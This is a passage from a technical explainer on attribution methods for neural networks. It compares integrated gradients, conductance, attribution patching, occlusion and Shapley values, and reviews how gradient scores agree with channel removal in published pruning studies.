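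$$\text{Influence}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,d\alpha$$

This measure credits a neuron for how sensitive the output is to it, regardless of how much the neuron changes. In the example, the slope with respect to $h$ is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the influence is 0.5. Leino and colleagues used the measure to find which channel of VGG-16 most favoured "sports car" over "convertible". That channel responded to the part of the picture showing the car's hard top.

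Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes $-x$ and passes it straight to the output, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, but the influence is $+1$. Their alternative, conductance, follows the change from each input through the neuron to the output:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

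A neuron now gets credit only for output changes that pass through it. Conductance gives $-1$ in the case just described and 1 in the earlier example. The conductances of all neurons in one hidden layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so completeness holds for each hidden layer.

The formula is slow to compute directly, because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found that the sum over inputs is unnecessary. Moving it inside the integral leaves $\sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\partial h_j/\partial x_i$, which by the chain rule is just the rate at which the neuron changes along the path. Therefore

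$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\bigg|_{x(k/n)}\left[h_j\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) - h_j\!\left(\tfrac{k-1}{n}\right)\right]$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this form neuron integrated gradients. At each of $n$ points along the path, a program runs the network forwards and backwards, then multiplies each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous point. Each neuron gets the same credit as in conductance, but ordinary gradient software can compute it for all neurons at once.

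"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" compares integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, an earlier method that propagates differences from a reference, rather than derivatives, through the network. DeepLIFT is also complete, and it is much faster because it needs no path. But it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function if they are implemented differently.

A less obvious weakness of conductance is that it can give a nonzero score to a hidden neuron that ends at its reference value. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that a hidden neuron may rise and fall while the input moves in a straight line. Suppose $h_1$ rises evenly from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, $h_2$ rises evenly from 0 to 1, and the output is $h_1(1 - 2h_2)$. The output is 0 at both ends, but conductance gives $h_1$ a score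 of 0.5 and $h_2$ a score of $-0.5$. The occlusion effect of $h_1$ is 0, because $h_1$ is already at its reference value and resetting it changes nothing.

For language models, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, also blend the inputs, using the vectors that represent the tokens because text itself cannot be blended. They developed their method for connections between components. The version for a single component is

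$$(a_c - a_c')\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{x(k/n)}$$

where $a_c'$ is the activation on the reference input. This is internal influence multiplied by the component's overall change. It equals conductance if the component moves at a constant rate along the path, but activations deep in a network rarely do. Completeness then fails. In the example with two neurons, this score gives $h_1$ 0 and $h_2$ $-0.5$, even though the output has not changed.

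### Paths between two sets of activations

A researcher can also blend the activations of a layer directly. Let $a$ be all the activations in the layer on the actual input and $a'$ those on the reference input. On a joint straight path, every component in the layer moves at the same time:

$$\text{Joint}_c = (a_c - a_c')\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a' + \alpha(a - a')}\,d\alpha$$

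The score credits a component with its share of the effect of moving the whole layer. A component with the same activation at both ends always scores 0, which is not true of conductance. The scores are complete, but if only the heads of one attention block in a transformer move while the incoming residual stream stays fixed, their scores add up to the effect of replacing all those heads together, not to the full difference between the two inputs.

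Marks and colleagues score sparse-autoencoder directions in this way. Their formula describes one component moving alone, but they compute it for all components of a block in the same passes, so in practice the components move together. Components in different blocks need separate passes because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The software library AutoCircuit uses fewer passes by blending every layer at once. Hanna and colleagues tested this shortcut on six tasks in GPT-2 small, and their own method found better circuits on five of them.

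On a single-component path, only the component being scored moves. The rest of its layer stays as it was, and later layers respond:

$$\text{Single}_c = (a_c - r)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a_c \leftarrow r + \alpha(a_c - r)}\,d\alpha$$

This score equals the occlusion effect, apart from sign. To prove it, let $\varphi(\alpha) = m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow r + \alpha(a_c - r))$. Then

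$$\varphi'(\alpha) = (a_c - r)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a_c \leftarrow r + \alpha(a_c - r)}$$

$$\text{Single}_c = \int_0^1 \varphi'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = m(x) - m(x \mid a_c \leftarrow r) = -E_c$$

The first line is the chain rule and the second is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The proof still holds with kinks such as those in ReLU, as long as the metric is continuous. The result is completeness applied to a single variable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes the same point about inputs. If only one input differs from the reference, that input receives the whole change in the output.

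If integrated gradients and occlusion use the same metric, inputs and averaging but still disagree about a component, then either the path also changed other components, the two methods used different reference values, or the integral had too few steps. Adding steps fixes only the last problem. Attribution patching is an extreme case of too few steps, since it uses a single gradient, taken at the end of the path where the component has its original value.

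Along a joint path, by contrast, the other components are also partly replaced, so the score mixes the component's effect when they are intact with its effect when they are replaced. If the metric is a quadratic function of the layer's activations, the joint score is the average of the effect of removing the component from the intact layer and the effect of restoring it when the whole layer has its reference values.

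### Choosing the reference and the steps

The reference should match the question, just as the replacement value should in occlusion. Marks and colleagues use a contrasting prompt as the reference when they have one, and zero when they have only a single input. A network's constant terms can make neurons active even on a black image, so conductance measured from a black image doesn't estimate the effect of setting neurons to zero.

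Lundstrom and colleagues describe a related problem with inputs, where black pixels get no credit if the reference is black, even in a photograph of a blackbird. A hidden component on a straight path also gets no credit if its activation equals its reference value. Averaging the scores over several references reduces the problem, and the scores then add up to $F(x)$ minus the average of $F$ over the references.

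The number of steps needed depends on how far apart the two ends are. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends 20 to 300. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared smaller numbers of steps with 300 and settled on 128. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three language tasks, found similarly good circuits with any number above 2, and chose 5. They suggest that a clean and a corrupted prompt produce much closer activations than a photograph and a black image do, and that finding a good circuit may not require accurate scores.

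The error also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses the middle of the step instead of the end. For smooth functions, the error then shrinks with the square of the number of steps, without extra gradient computations. Part of this advantage disappears in ReLU networks, where the gradient changes abruptly.

A one-step estimate can be more accurate if it uses the gradient halfway along the path instead of the gradient at the starting point, which attribution patching uses. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared the two as estimates of the effect of replacing a model's whole state at one position. The midpoint estimate was close to the true effect. When the data contained each pair of prompts in both orders, the starting-point error was about twice as large as the midpoint error and had the opposite sign.

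With some metrics, the gradient at the starting point is unusable. Hanna and colleagues note that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own clean output is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run. Its gradient there is also zero, so attribution patching would give every component a score of 0. Gradients taken elsewhere on the path avoid this problem.

### Nonlinearities and absolute values

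Scoring a neuron before rather than after its nonlinearity can change the estimated effect but not the true one. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $-1$ on the clean prompt and 2 on the contrasting one, so it outputs 0 and 2. Replacing its clean input with the contrasting one has the same effect as replacing its output, because the output depends only on the input. For attribution patching on the clean run, the score after the ReLU is 2 times the gradient with respect to the output. The score before the ReLU is $3 \times 0 = 0$, because the ReLU's slope at $-1$ is zero. Scoring after the nonlinearity is safer here because it avoids multiplying by that zero slope.

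When the replacement value is zero, the score is the same whether it is computed before or after a ReLU. A ReLU leaves a positive number and its gradient unchanged, and a negative input gives a score of 0 in both places. With a GELU, the two scores usually differ.

An attention head's queries and keys feed into a softmax, which can be just as flat. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after that. Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two forward passes. The network's output has the same problem, because a probability close to 1 can hardly rise. Both Dhamdhere and colleagues and Shrikumar and colleagues therefore score the logit instead.

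Taking absolute values before averaging over prompts stops scores from cancelling between prompts, but scores can also cancel between positions within a prompt. If a head scores $+2$ at one token and $-2$ at another, its total for the prompt is 0, and so is the absolute value of that total. Marks and colleagues keep positions separate when all prompts follow the same template, and sum the scores over positions within each prompt when they do not.

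*MIB*, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, ranks components by signed score to find those that help the model perform a task, and by absolute score to find those with a strong effect, whether helpful or harmful.

### Costs and a check on the arithmetic

The table gives the approximate number of passes needed to score every component on one input or pair of inputs. $n$ is the number of steps, $L$ is the number of layers scored separately, and $K$ is the number of components.

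| Score | Passes | Do a layer's scores add up to the change in the metric? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | No |
| Internal influence | $n$ forward, $n$ backward | No |
| Neuron integrated gradients | $n+1$ forward, $n$ backward | Yes |
| Average gradient on the input path, times activation difference | $n+1$ forward, $n$ backward | Not in general |
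| Joint activation path | $nL$ forward, $nL$ backward | Yes, for the components moved |
| Single-component path | $nK$ forward, $nK$ backward | No, but each score matches its own occlusion effect |
| Occlusion | $K+1$ forward | No |

GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, so five integration steps require 5 backward passes on the input path, 60 on joint activation paths and 720 on single-component paths. Occlusion needs only 145 forward passes and gives the exact answer, so there is no reason to rank heads by single-component integration. Single-component integration is instead useful for explaining why other scores disagree with occlusion.

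Running times are not always proportional to these counts. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues measured 14 seconds for the gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference, 564 seconds for neuron integrated gradients with 10 steps, and 1,083 seconds with 100. Ten times as many steps took less than twice as long, and the researchers expected better batching to reduce the times.

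Completeness provides a check on whether $n$ is large enough, because the signed scores of all components in a layer should add up to approximately $F(x) - F(x')$. For the neuron that feeds $\min(h,1)$, where the true change is 1, neuron integrated gradients gives 0.8 with 5 steps and 0.96 with 25. A common target is a gap of at most 5%. If only one attention block is varied, $F(x')$ should be replaced by the output of a run in which all heads in that block have their reference values.

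The check works only if the scores are complete and keep their signs. For attribution patching, a gap shows that the network is nonlinear between the two states, and adding steps can't reduce it because the method uses a single gradient. Individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small, because an overestimate for one component can offset an underestimate for another. Doubling $n$ and checking whether the ranking changes is a more direct test.

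## Why the two rankings differ, worked by hand

A gradient score can disagree with occlusion even when both use the same reference, either because it samples too few gradients or because it changes other components at the same time. Three functions, simple enough to work by hand, show these causes separately.

In each function, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are activations in one layer, the function's value is the metric, and the reference state is zero. The table lists the scores in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. It gives occlusion as the drop in the metric, so a helpful component has a positive score under every method.

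| Pattern | Function and state | Occlusion | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients, joint path | Drop when all are zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | $\min(a,1)+0.5b$ at $a=3$, $b=1$ | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Redundancy | $\min(a+b,1)+0.3c$, all at 1 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Joint necessity | $ab+0.7c$, all at 1 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 | 1.7 |

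### Saturation

In the saturated function, setting $a$ to zero lowers the metric from 1.5 to 0.5, and setting $b$ to zero lowers it to 1. Removing $a$ therefore has twice the effect of removing $b$. But $\min(a,1)$ is flat at $a=3$, so gradient times activation scores $a$ at zero and ranks $b$ first. Integrated gradients ranks $a$ first, as occlusion does, with a score of $3 \times 1/3 = 1$, because the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and zero after that.

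Real networks have flat regions like this. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) dimmed 30 photographs by a factor $\alpha$ and recorded the activations inside Inception, an image classifier. Once $\alpha$ passed 0.6, the activation vector of the deepest layer (50,176 neurons) was within a cosine distance of 0.01 of its value on the full photograph. Most of the change happened at lower brightness, so a gradient taken at the full photograph doesn't measure it.

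When the function bends the other way, the gradient score is too large. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x-10)$. At $x=11$ the output is 1, so setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1. The slope is also 1, so gradient times activation is 11. A plain gradient can therefore rank an unimportant component near the top, as well as an important one near the bottom.

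### Redundancy

In the redundant function, $a+b$ is 2, but the first term, $\min(a+b,1)$, is capped at 1. Removing either $a$ or $b$ leaves the sum at 1 and the metric unchanged. Their gradients are also zero, because the first term is flat at this point. Occlusion and the plain gradient therefore both give a nonzero score only to $c$, although removing $a$ and $b$ together lowers the metric by 1 out of a total of 1.3. On the joint path, $a+b$ equals $2\alpha$, so the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and zero for the rest, and $a$ and $b$ each score 0.5. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje used the same $\min(a+b,1)$ to show that removal and gradients can both miss a component for the same reason, so a low score from both methods doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

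Redundant components can also have large gradients. Suppose the metric is $\max(a,b)$, with $a=1.1$ and $b=1$. Removing $a$ lowers the metric by only 0.1, because the maximum is then $b$, but gradient times activation gives $a$ a score of 1.1. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports a similar pattern in transformers trained to sort. Removing components with high gradient scores one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.1%, but removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. A researcher relying on single removals would have dismissed the group, even though the gradient scores overestimated each member.

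### Joint necessity

The product $ab$ disappears if either factor does, so removing either one lowers the output by 1. Gradient times activation also gives each factor 1, because the slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which is 1. On the joint path, $b$ grows along with $a$, so the slope with respect to $a$ is $\alpha$. This averages one half, so each factor scores 0.5. The joint path therefore ranks $c$ first, whereas occlusion ranks it last.

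Both orders are correct. Occlusion gives $a$ a score of 1 because removing $a$ alone lowers the metric by 1. The joint path gives it 0.5, an equal share of what $a$ and $b$ produce together. The occlusion scores add up to 2.7, although the whole metric is 1.7, because $a$ and $b$ each receive the full value of their product.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for these patterns among the connections inside GPT-2 small. They call joint necessity an AND gate, redundancy an OR gate, and separate contributions that add up an ADDER gate. Noising misses redundant components and denoising misses jointly necessary ones, a contrast *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes with the same AND and OR gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore ran both searches on the John-and-Mary task. They labelled connections found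 only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as ADDER.

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times for each receiving component, and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. For AND gates, removing one connection moved it about as far as removing two. For OR gates, removing one moved it very little. For ADDER gates, removing two moved it clearly further than removing one. The inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same known function, while the inputs to an AND gate usually came from components with different functions.

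These results show that all three patterns occur in a trained language model, but they don't show how common each is, because the proportions varied with the search method. The labels also depend on the two searches keeping similar numbers of connections. If one search keeps many more than the other, some ADDER connections are mislabeled as AND or OR.

The study also explains why repeated searches can return different circuits. If a search removes connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal has little effect, it will discard the first member it tests of a redundant pair. The other member then becomes essential, so the order of the search determines which one is kept. Gradient estimates taken on the clean run fail to identify either one as important.

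### Curvature and interaction

With a reference of zero, all three scores multiply $a$ by a slope. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) set out this common form in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For a metric $m(a,b)$, gradient times activation uses the slope $\partial m/\partial a$ at the actual state. Occlusion uses the average of that slope as $a$ alone moves from zero to its actual value, and the joint path uses the average as $a$ and $b$ move together.

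Gradient times activation therefore differs from occlusion only when the slope for $a$ changes as $a$ itself changes (curvature). Occlusion differs from the joint path only when the slope for $a$ changes as other components change (interaction).

A quadratic metric keeps the two effects apart. If $m = pa + qa^2 + rab$, the scores for $a$ are:

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | $pa + 2qa^2 + rab$ |
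| Occlusion | $pa + qa^2 + rab$ |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | $pa + qa^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}rab$ |

The plain gradient counts the curved term twice, and occlusion credits $a$ with the whole term it shares with $b$. These two facts explain the scores in the three worked functions. In the saturated function, $a$ and $b$ don't interact, so occlusion and the joint path agree. In the other two, the metric is linear in $a$ when $b$ is held at 1, so the plain gradient and occlusion agree.

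Whether an effect counts as curvature or interaction can depend on how large the researcher makes the components. Suppose $a$ and $b$ in the redundant function count as one component. Removing it lowers the output by 1, but its gradient score is 0, so the pair behaves like a saturated component. In the joint-necessity function, removing the pair also lowers the output by 1, but its gradient score is 2. Scoring larger groups therefore lets occlusion detect redundancy within each group, but can make the gradient estimate less accurate.

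### Sharing out a joint effect

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to divide an effect that several components produce together. The calculation starts with every component at its reference value and restores them one at a time. A component's score is the change in the metric when it is restored, averaged over all possible orders. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version Baseline Shapley, because the reference value stands for a component's absence.

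In the redundant function, restoring $a$ before $b$ adds 1 and restoring it after $b$ adds nothing, so the Shapley value of $a$ is 0.5. In the joint-necessity function, restoring $a$ before $b$ adds nothing and restoring it after $b$ adds 1, which also gives 0.5. The Shapley value matches joint-path integrated gradients on all three worked functions.

The two methods can differ when components enter a function unequally. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, expand a network's output around the reference as a sum of terms. Some terms involve one variable and others involve several. They then prove what share of each term every method gives to each variable. Occlusion gives each member of an interaction the whole term, integrated gradients divides the term in proportion to the exponents, and the Shapley value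 divides it equally. For the metric $a^2b$ with both components at 1, the scores are:

| Score | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, joint path | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) argues that an unequal split suits a venture in which people who put in more deserve a larger return, and that an equal split suits neighbouring pixels, which should receive similar scores.

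The choice matters more for $\min(a,b)$ at $a=1$ and $b=3$, an example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Removing either component lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to each, but integrated gradients gives 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$, because $a$ is the smaller of the two all along the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje discuss a rule of their own that also gives everything to the smaller input, and they call the result misleading because both inputs are relevant. The zero is a false negative for anyone searching for components, because $b$ is essential but joint-path integration ranks it last.

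The two methods are nevertheless closely related. Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley method, which economists use to divide the cost of a shared project. It can be thought of as a Shapley value in which every component is split into many tiny pieces and the pieces are added in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction of each component has been added, so the components follow the straight joint path.

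Shapley values take far more computation. One ordering of GPT-2 small's 144 heads takes about 144 forward passes, so averaging over just 100 random orderings takes about 14,400 passes per prompt. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also suggests that mixtures of actual and reference values may be unlike anything that occurred in training, and so may produce misleading scores. Integrated gradients has a similar weakness, since the blended states on its path may be just as different from those in training.

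### Matching the score to the question

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair score. A variable should receive all of its independent effect, an interaction should go only to the variables involved in it, and the shares of an interaction should add up to the whole. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all three. Occlusion violates the third because it gives the full interaction to every variable involved.

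These principles are reasonable for dividing up an output but a poor guide for an engineer deciding whether to delete one component. In the joint-necessity function, deleting $a$ lowers the output by 1, so a fair share of 0.5 would underestimate that drop by half.

The gradient alone, without multiplication by the activation, measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a component. Ancona and colleagues show how this differs from the component's contribution to the output, using two investments that together grow to $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar adds $10 to the final sum if it goes into the second investment, but only $1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final sum and the second only $10,000. Ranking components by the gradient therefore suits a researcher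 who wants to nudge a model's behaviour, but explaining the present output requires accounting for their activations as well.

One score per component can't answer all these questions when components interact. In the joint-necessity function, removing $a$ alone, $b$ alone or both together lowers the output by 1. Scores that match the single removals are therefore 1 and 1, which add up to 2 rather than the joint effect of 1. Ancona and colleagues generalize this for the methods they compare, proving that the scores add up to the removal effect for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

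They also measured how far the methods fall short on image and text classifiers. They removed random groups of input features and compared the change in output with the sum of the features' scores. They drew 100 groups of each size, from a single feature up to about 80% of them. Occlusion predicted the effect of small groups best, but the correlation between its summed scores and the change in output fell steadily as the groups grew. Integrated gradients better captured the combined effect of many features.

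In one example, a network classified a handwritten zero. Removing pixels in order of their occlusion scores changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing them in order of their integrated gradients scores had the larger effect. These tests ranked inputs rather than internal components, but the arithmetic is the same for channels or heads.

### When the methods agree

If everything after a component is linear, the metric is $wa$ plus terms that do not contain the component's activation $a$. The slope is $w$ everywhere, so gradient times activation, occlusion and integrated gradients all give $wa$ with a reference of zero. With another reference $r$, occlusion and integrated gradients give $w(a-r)$, and so does the gradient method if the gradient is multiplied by $a-r$ instead of $a$.

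Two of the methods can agree under weaker conditions. The plain gradient matches occlusion if the metric is linear in the component being scored while the others stay fixed. Occlusion matches joint-path integration if the components that change don't interact, no matter how nonlinear their separate effects are.

Transformers rarely meet the full condition, even in the last layer, because normalization still follows it. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks attention heads by their direct contributions to the gap between two answers' logits. It warns that these contributions may not add up to the effect of intervening on the heads, because the final normalization and later interactions can be nonlinear.

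Many image classifiers do meet it at the penultimate layer, whose output goes through a single linear layer to become the logits. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, prove a theorem about this case. They rank concepts, which are learned directions in a layer's activations. A layer's activation vector is approximately $\sum_i u_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $u_i$ is how strongly it is present. If the last layer has weights $w$ and constant $\beta$, the logit computed from this approximation is

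$$y = \beta + \sum_i u_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$$

Each concept contributes $u_i(v_i\cdot w)$, and setting $u_i$ to zero removes exactly that amount. Gradient times activation and integrated gradients from zero give the same number. The paper's derivation mistakenly halves this number for integrated gradients, but that doesn't affect the order. RISE, which averages the output over many random maskings, gives different numbers but the same order.

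The theorem does not cover the gradient alone. Suppose two concepts have strengths 4 and 1, and their directions have weights 0.5 and 1.5. The first contributes more to the logit (2 versus 1.5), but the gradient ranks the second higher because its weight is larger.

The theorem calls gradient times activation, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE "optimal", in the sense that no other method can do better on three tests:

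- **Deletion** removes concepts from the highest score to the lowest and records the logit after each step. A faster fall is better.
- **Insertion** starts with every concept at zero and restores them, highest score first. A faster rise is better.
- **Fidelity** removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the logit with the sum of the group's scores.

Because the logit is a sum, removing the largest contributions first always makes it fall as fast as possible, and restoring them first makes it rise as fast as possible. The fidelity correlation is exactly 1. This result is close to a tautology, since the methods rank the concepts in the order of the same contributions that the tests remove. It doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful or that they capture everything in the layer. It also applies only to one class's logit. The probability of that class depends on the other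 logits too, so ranking concepts by their effect on the probability may give a different order.

The theorem does justify using whichever of the four methods needs the least computation at that layer. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) rely on it in *ConSim*, a study of how well concept explanations help someone predict a language classifier's answers. They split the classifiers at the penultimate layer and chose gradient times activation because it is simple and efficient.

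Earlier layers have no such guarantee, because nonlinear operations follow them. Fel and colleagues tested eight importance methods after each of four successive blocks of ResNet50, an image classifier, using ten classes of photographs. On all three tests, the scores generally became more faithful towards the end of the network, as the theory predicts, since fewer nonlinear steps remain. But the concepts themselves also did better in late layers on separate quality tests, such as how accurately they reconstructed the activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nonlinearity on the rankings.

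## Convolutional networks: gradient scores compared with removal

Most direct comparisons between gradient scores and removal in convolutional networks come from pruning research between 2016 and 2019. Removing every channel in turn takes too long to repeat throughout pruning, so engineers looked for a score that is faster to compute and ranks channels in nearly the same order. They found that gradient scores agreed well with the effects of removing single channels, provided they computed the scores at the right place in the network. Researchers have since disputed whether even the exact removal ranking is a good guide to pruning.

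### Removing every channel of VGG-16

Molchanov and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 pretrained on general photographs to distinguish 200 species of bird. They then removed each of its 4,224 channels, one at a time, and measured the loss on nearly 6,000 training images. They call the resulting order the oracle ranking, because it is exact for any single removal. Many channels had almost no effect, and removing some of them slightly lowered the loss. The typical channel mattered less in deeper layers, but every layer had some channels near the top of the ranking and some near the bottom.

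Their gradient score averages gradient times activation over a channel's grid, takes the absolute value for each image, and then averages over images. They compared it with the channel's mean activation, the size of its weights, and Optimal Brain Damage, a 1990 method that uses the second derivative of the loss and ignores the gradient. The table gives each score's average within-layer rank correlation with the absolute change in loss. ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

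| Network and task | Gradient times activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Mean activation | Weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The gradient score came first on all four specialised tasks, but on ImageNet it did no better than ranking by weight size, which requires no data.

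Agreement also varied between the 13 convolutional layers of the bird classifier:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Mean activation | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

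The first layer has the best agreement even though the most nonlinear steps follow it, so those steps can't be the only source of error. One possible reason is that rank correlation gives every channel equal weight. In a layer with hundreds of channels that hardly affect the loss, small errors can reorder most of the list without changing the order of the few channels at the top.

Comparing channels from different layers was much harder. The correlation over all 4,224 channels was only 0.14, but rescaling the scores within each layer raised it to 0.73. Much of the problem probably comes from averaging over the grid, since the Taylor estimate of a channel's effect is a sum. VGG-16's grids shrink from 224 by 224 positions to 14 by 14, so averaging divides scores in the first layer by 256 times as much as scores in the last. Averaging doesn't affect the ranking within a layer, because all grids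 there are the same size.

The researchers also pruned the network using the oracle ranking itself, without retraining. Accuracy held up better when they started with the channels whose removal changed the loss least, in either direction, than when they started with those whose removal lowered it most. A channel that seems harmful on its own can still have a large effect on the network, and removing several such channels makes the network unstable.

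### Deeper networks and batch normalization

In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues revised the score and tested it on deeper networks. They placed a gate on each channel just after batch normalization and squared the derivative of the loss with respect to that gate. This derivative sums the contributions from all grid positions, so it needs no rescaling between layers. For comparison, they set each channel to zero in turn and measured the change in loss on a few thousand ImageNet images.

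ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201 are deep networks with connections that skip layers. VGG11-BN is a smaller relative of VGG-16 that adds batch normalization. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effect of removal.

| Network | 2019 score, within layers | 2019 score, all layers | 2016 score, within layers | 2016 score, all layers | Weight size, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.870 | 0.965 | 0.586 | 0.287 | 0.587 |
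| VGG11-BN | 0.974 | 0.999 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.812 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.849 | 0.932 | 0.699 | 0.472 | 0.300 |

The paper's headline figure, a correlation above 93%, is for rankings over all layers. It partly reflects how well the scores separate important layers from unimportant ones. A researcher choosing among the channels of one layer should expect the lower within-layer figures.

A smaller network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), shows how much the position of the gate matters. Each of its blocks contains two convolutions. Batch normalization directly follows only the first, so the second convolution's gate stays in the same place throughout.

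| Score | First convolution | Second convolution | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate after batch normalization | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| Same, with second-order terms | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| Same gate, each example scored separately | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.924 |
| Gate before batch normalization | 0.275 | 0.811 | 0.295 |
| Same gate, each example scored separately | 0.642 | 0.746 | 0.900 |
| Weight size | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.861 |

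Adding second derivatives raised the correlation only slightly, so curvature was a small source of error here. Moving the gate in front of batch normalization lowered the correlation for the first convolution from 0.955 to 0.275.

The paper does not explain the drop in detail, but batch normalization may be the cause. During training, it divides each channel by that channel's standard deviation over the batch. If a gate before this step shrinks the channel by 1%, the standard deviation also shrinks by 1%, and the output stays the same. The derivative with respect to the gate is therefore almost zero, however important the channel is. Single examples still have nonzero derivatives that cancel only when summed over the batch, which would explain why scoring examples separately recovers much of the agreement. A gate placed after batch normalization avoids the problem and also scales the constant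 that batch normalization adds to the channel.

### Contributions that cancel

Training drives the average gradient of the loss towards zero, so Optimal Brain Damage drops the first-order term. But gradients for single images remain large and cancel only when averaged with their signs. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues therefore took absolute values before averaging over images.

The same choice arises when a researcher scores a channel through the weights that produce it. If $g_s$ is the gradient for weight $w_s$, there are two ways to combine the weights:

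$$\Big(\sum_s g_s w_s\Big)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_s (g_s w_s)^2$$

The first formula is the square of the Taylor estimate for removing all the weights together. In the 2019 study, Molchanov and colleagues found that it agreed very poorly with removal for large groups, because the averaged gradients are close to zero in a trained network. They used the second formula for weights because its squared terms can't cancel.

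But some effects really do cancel. If two weights contribute $+2$ and $-2$ in a linear network, removing both changes nothing. The first formula correctly gives 0, while the second gives 8. This may be why scoring examples separately made the gate after batch normalization less accurate, since the removal test measures the change in average loss, in which a channel's good effects on some images offset its bad effects on others.

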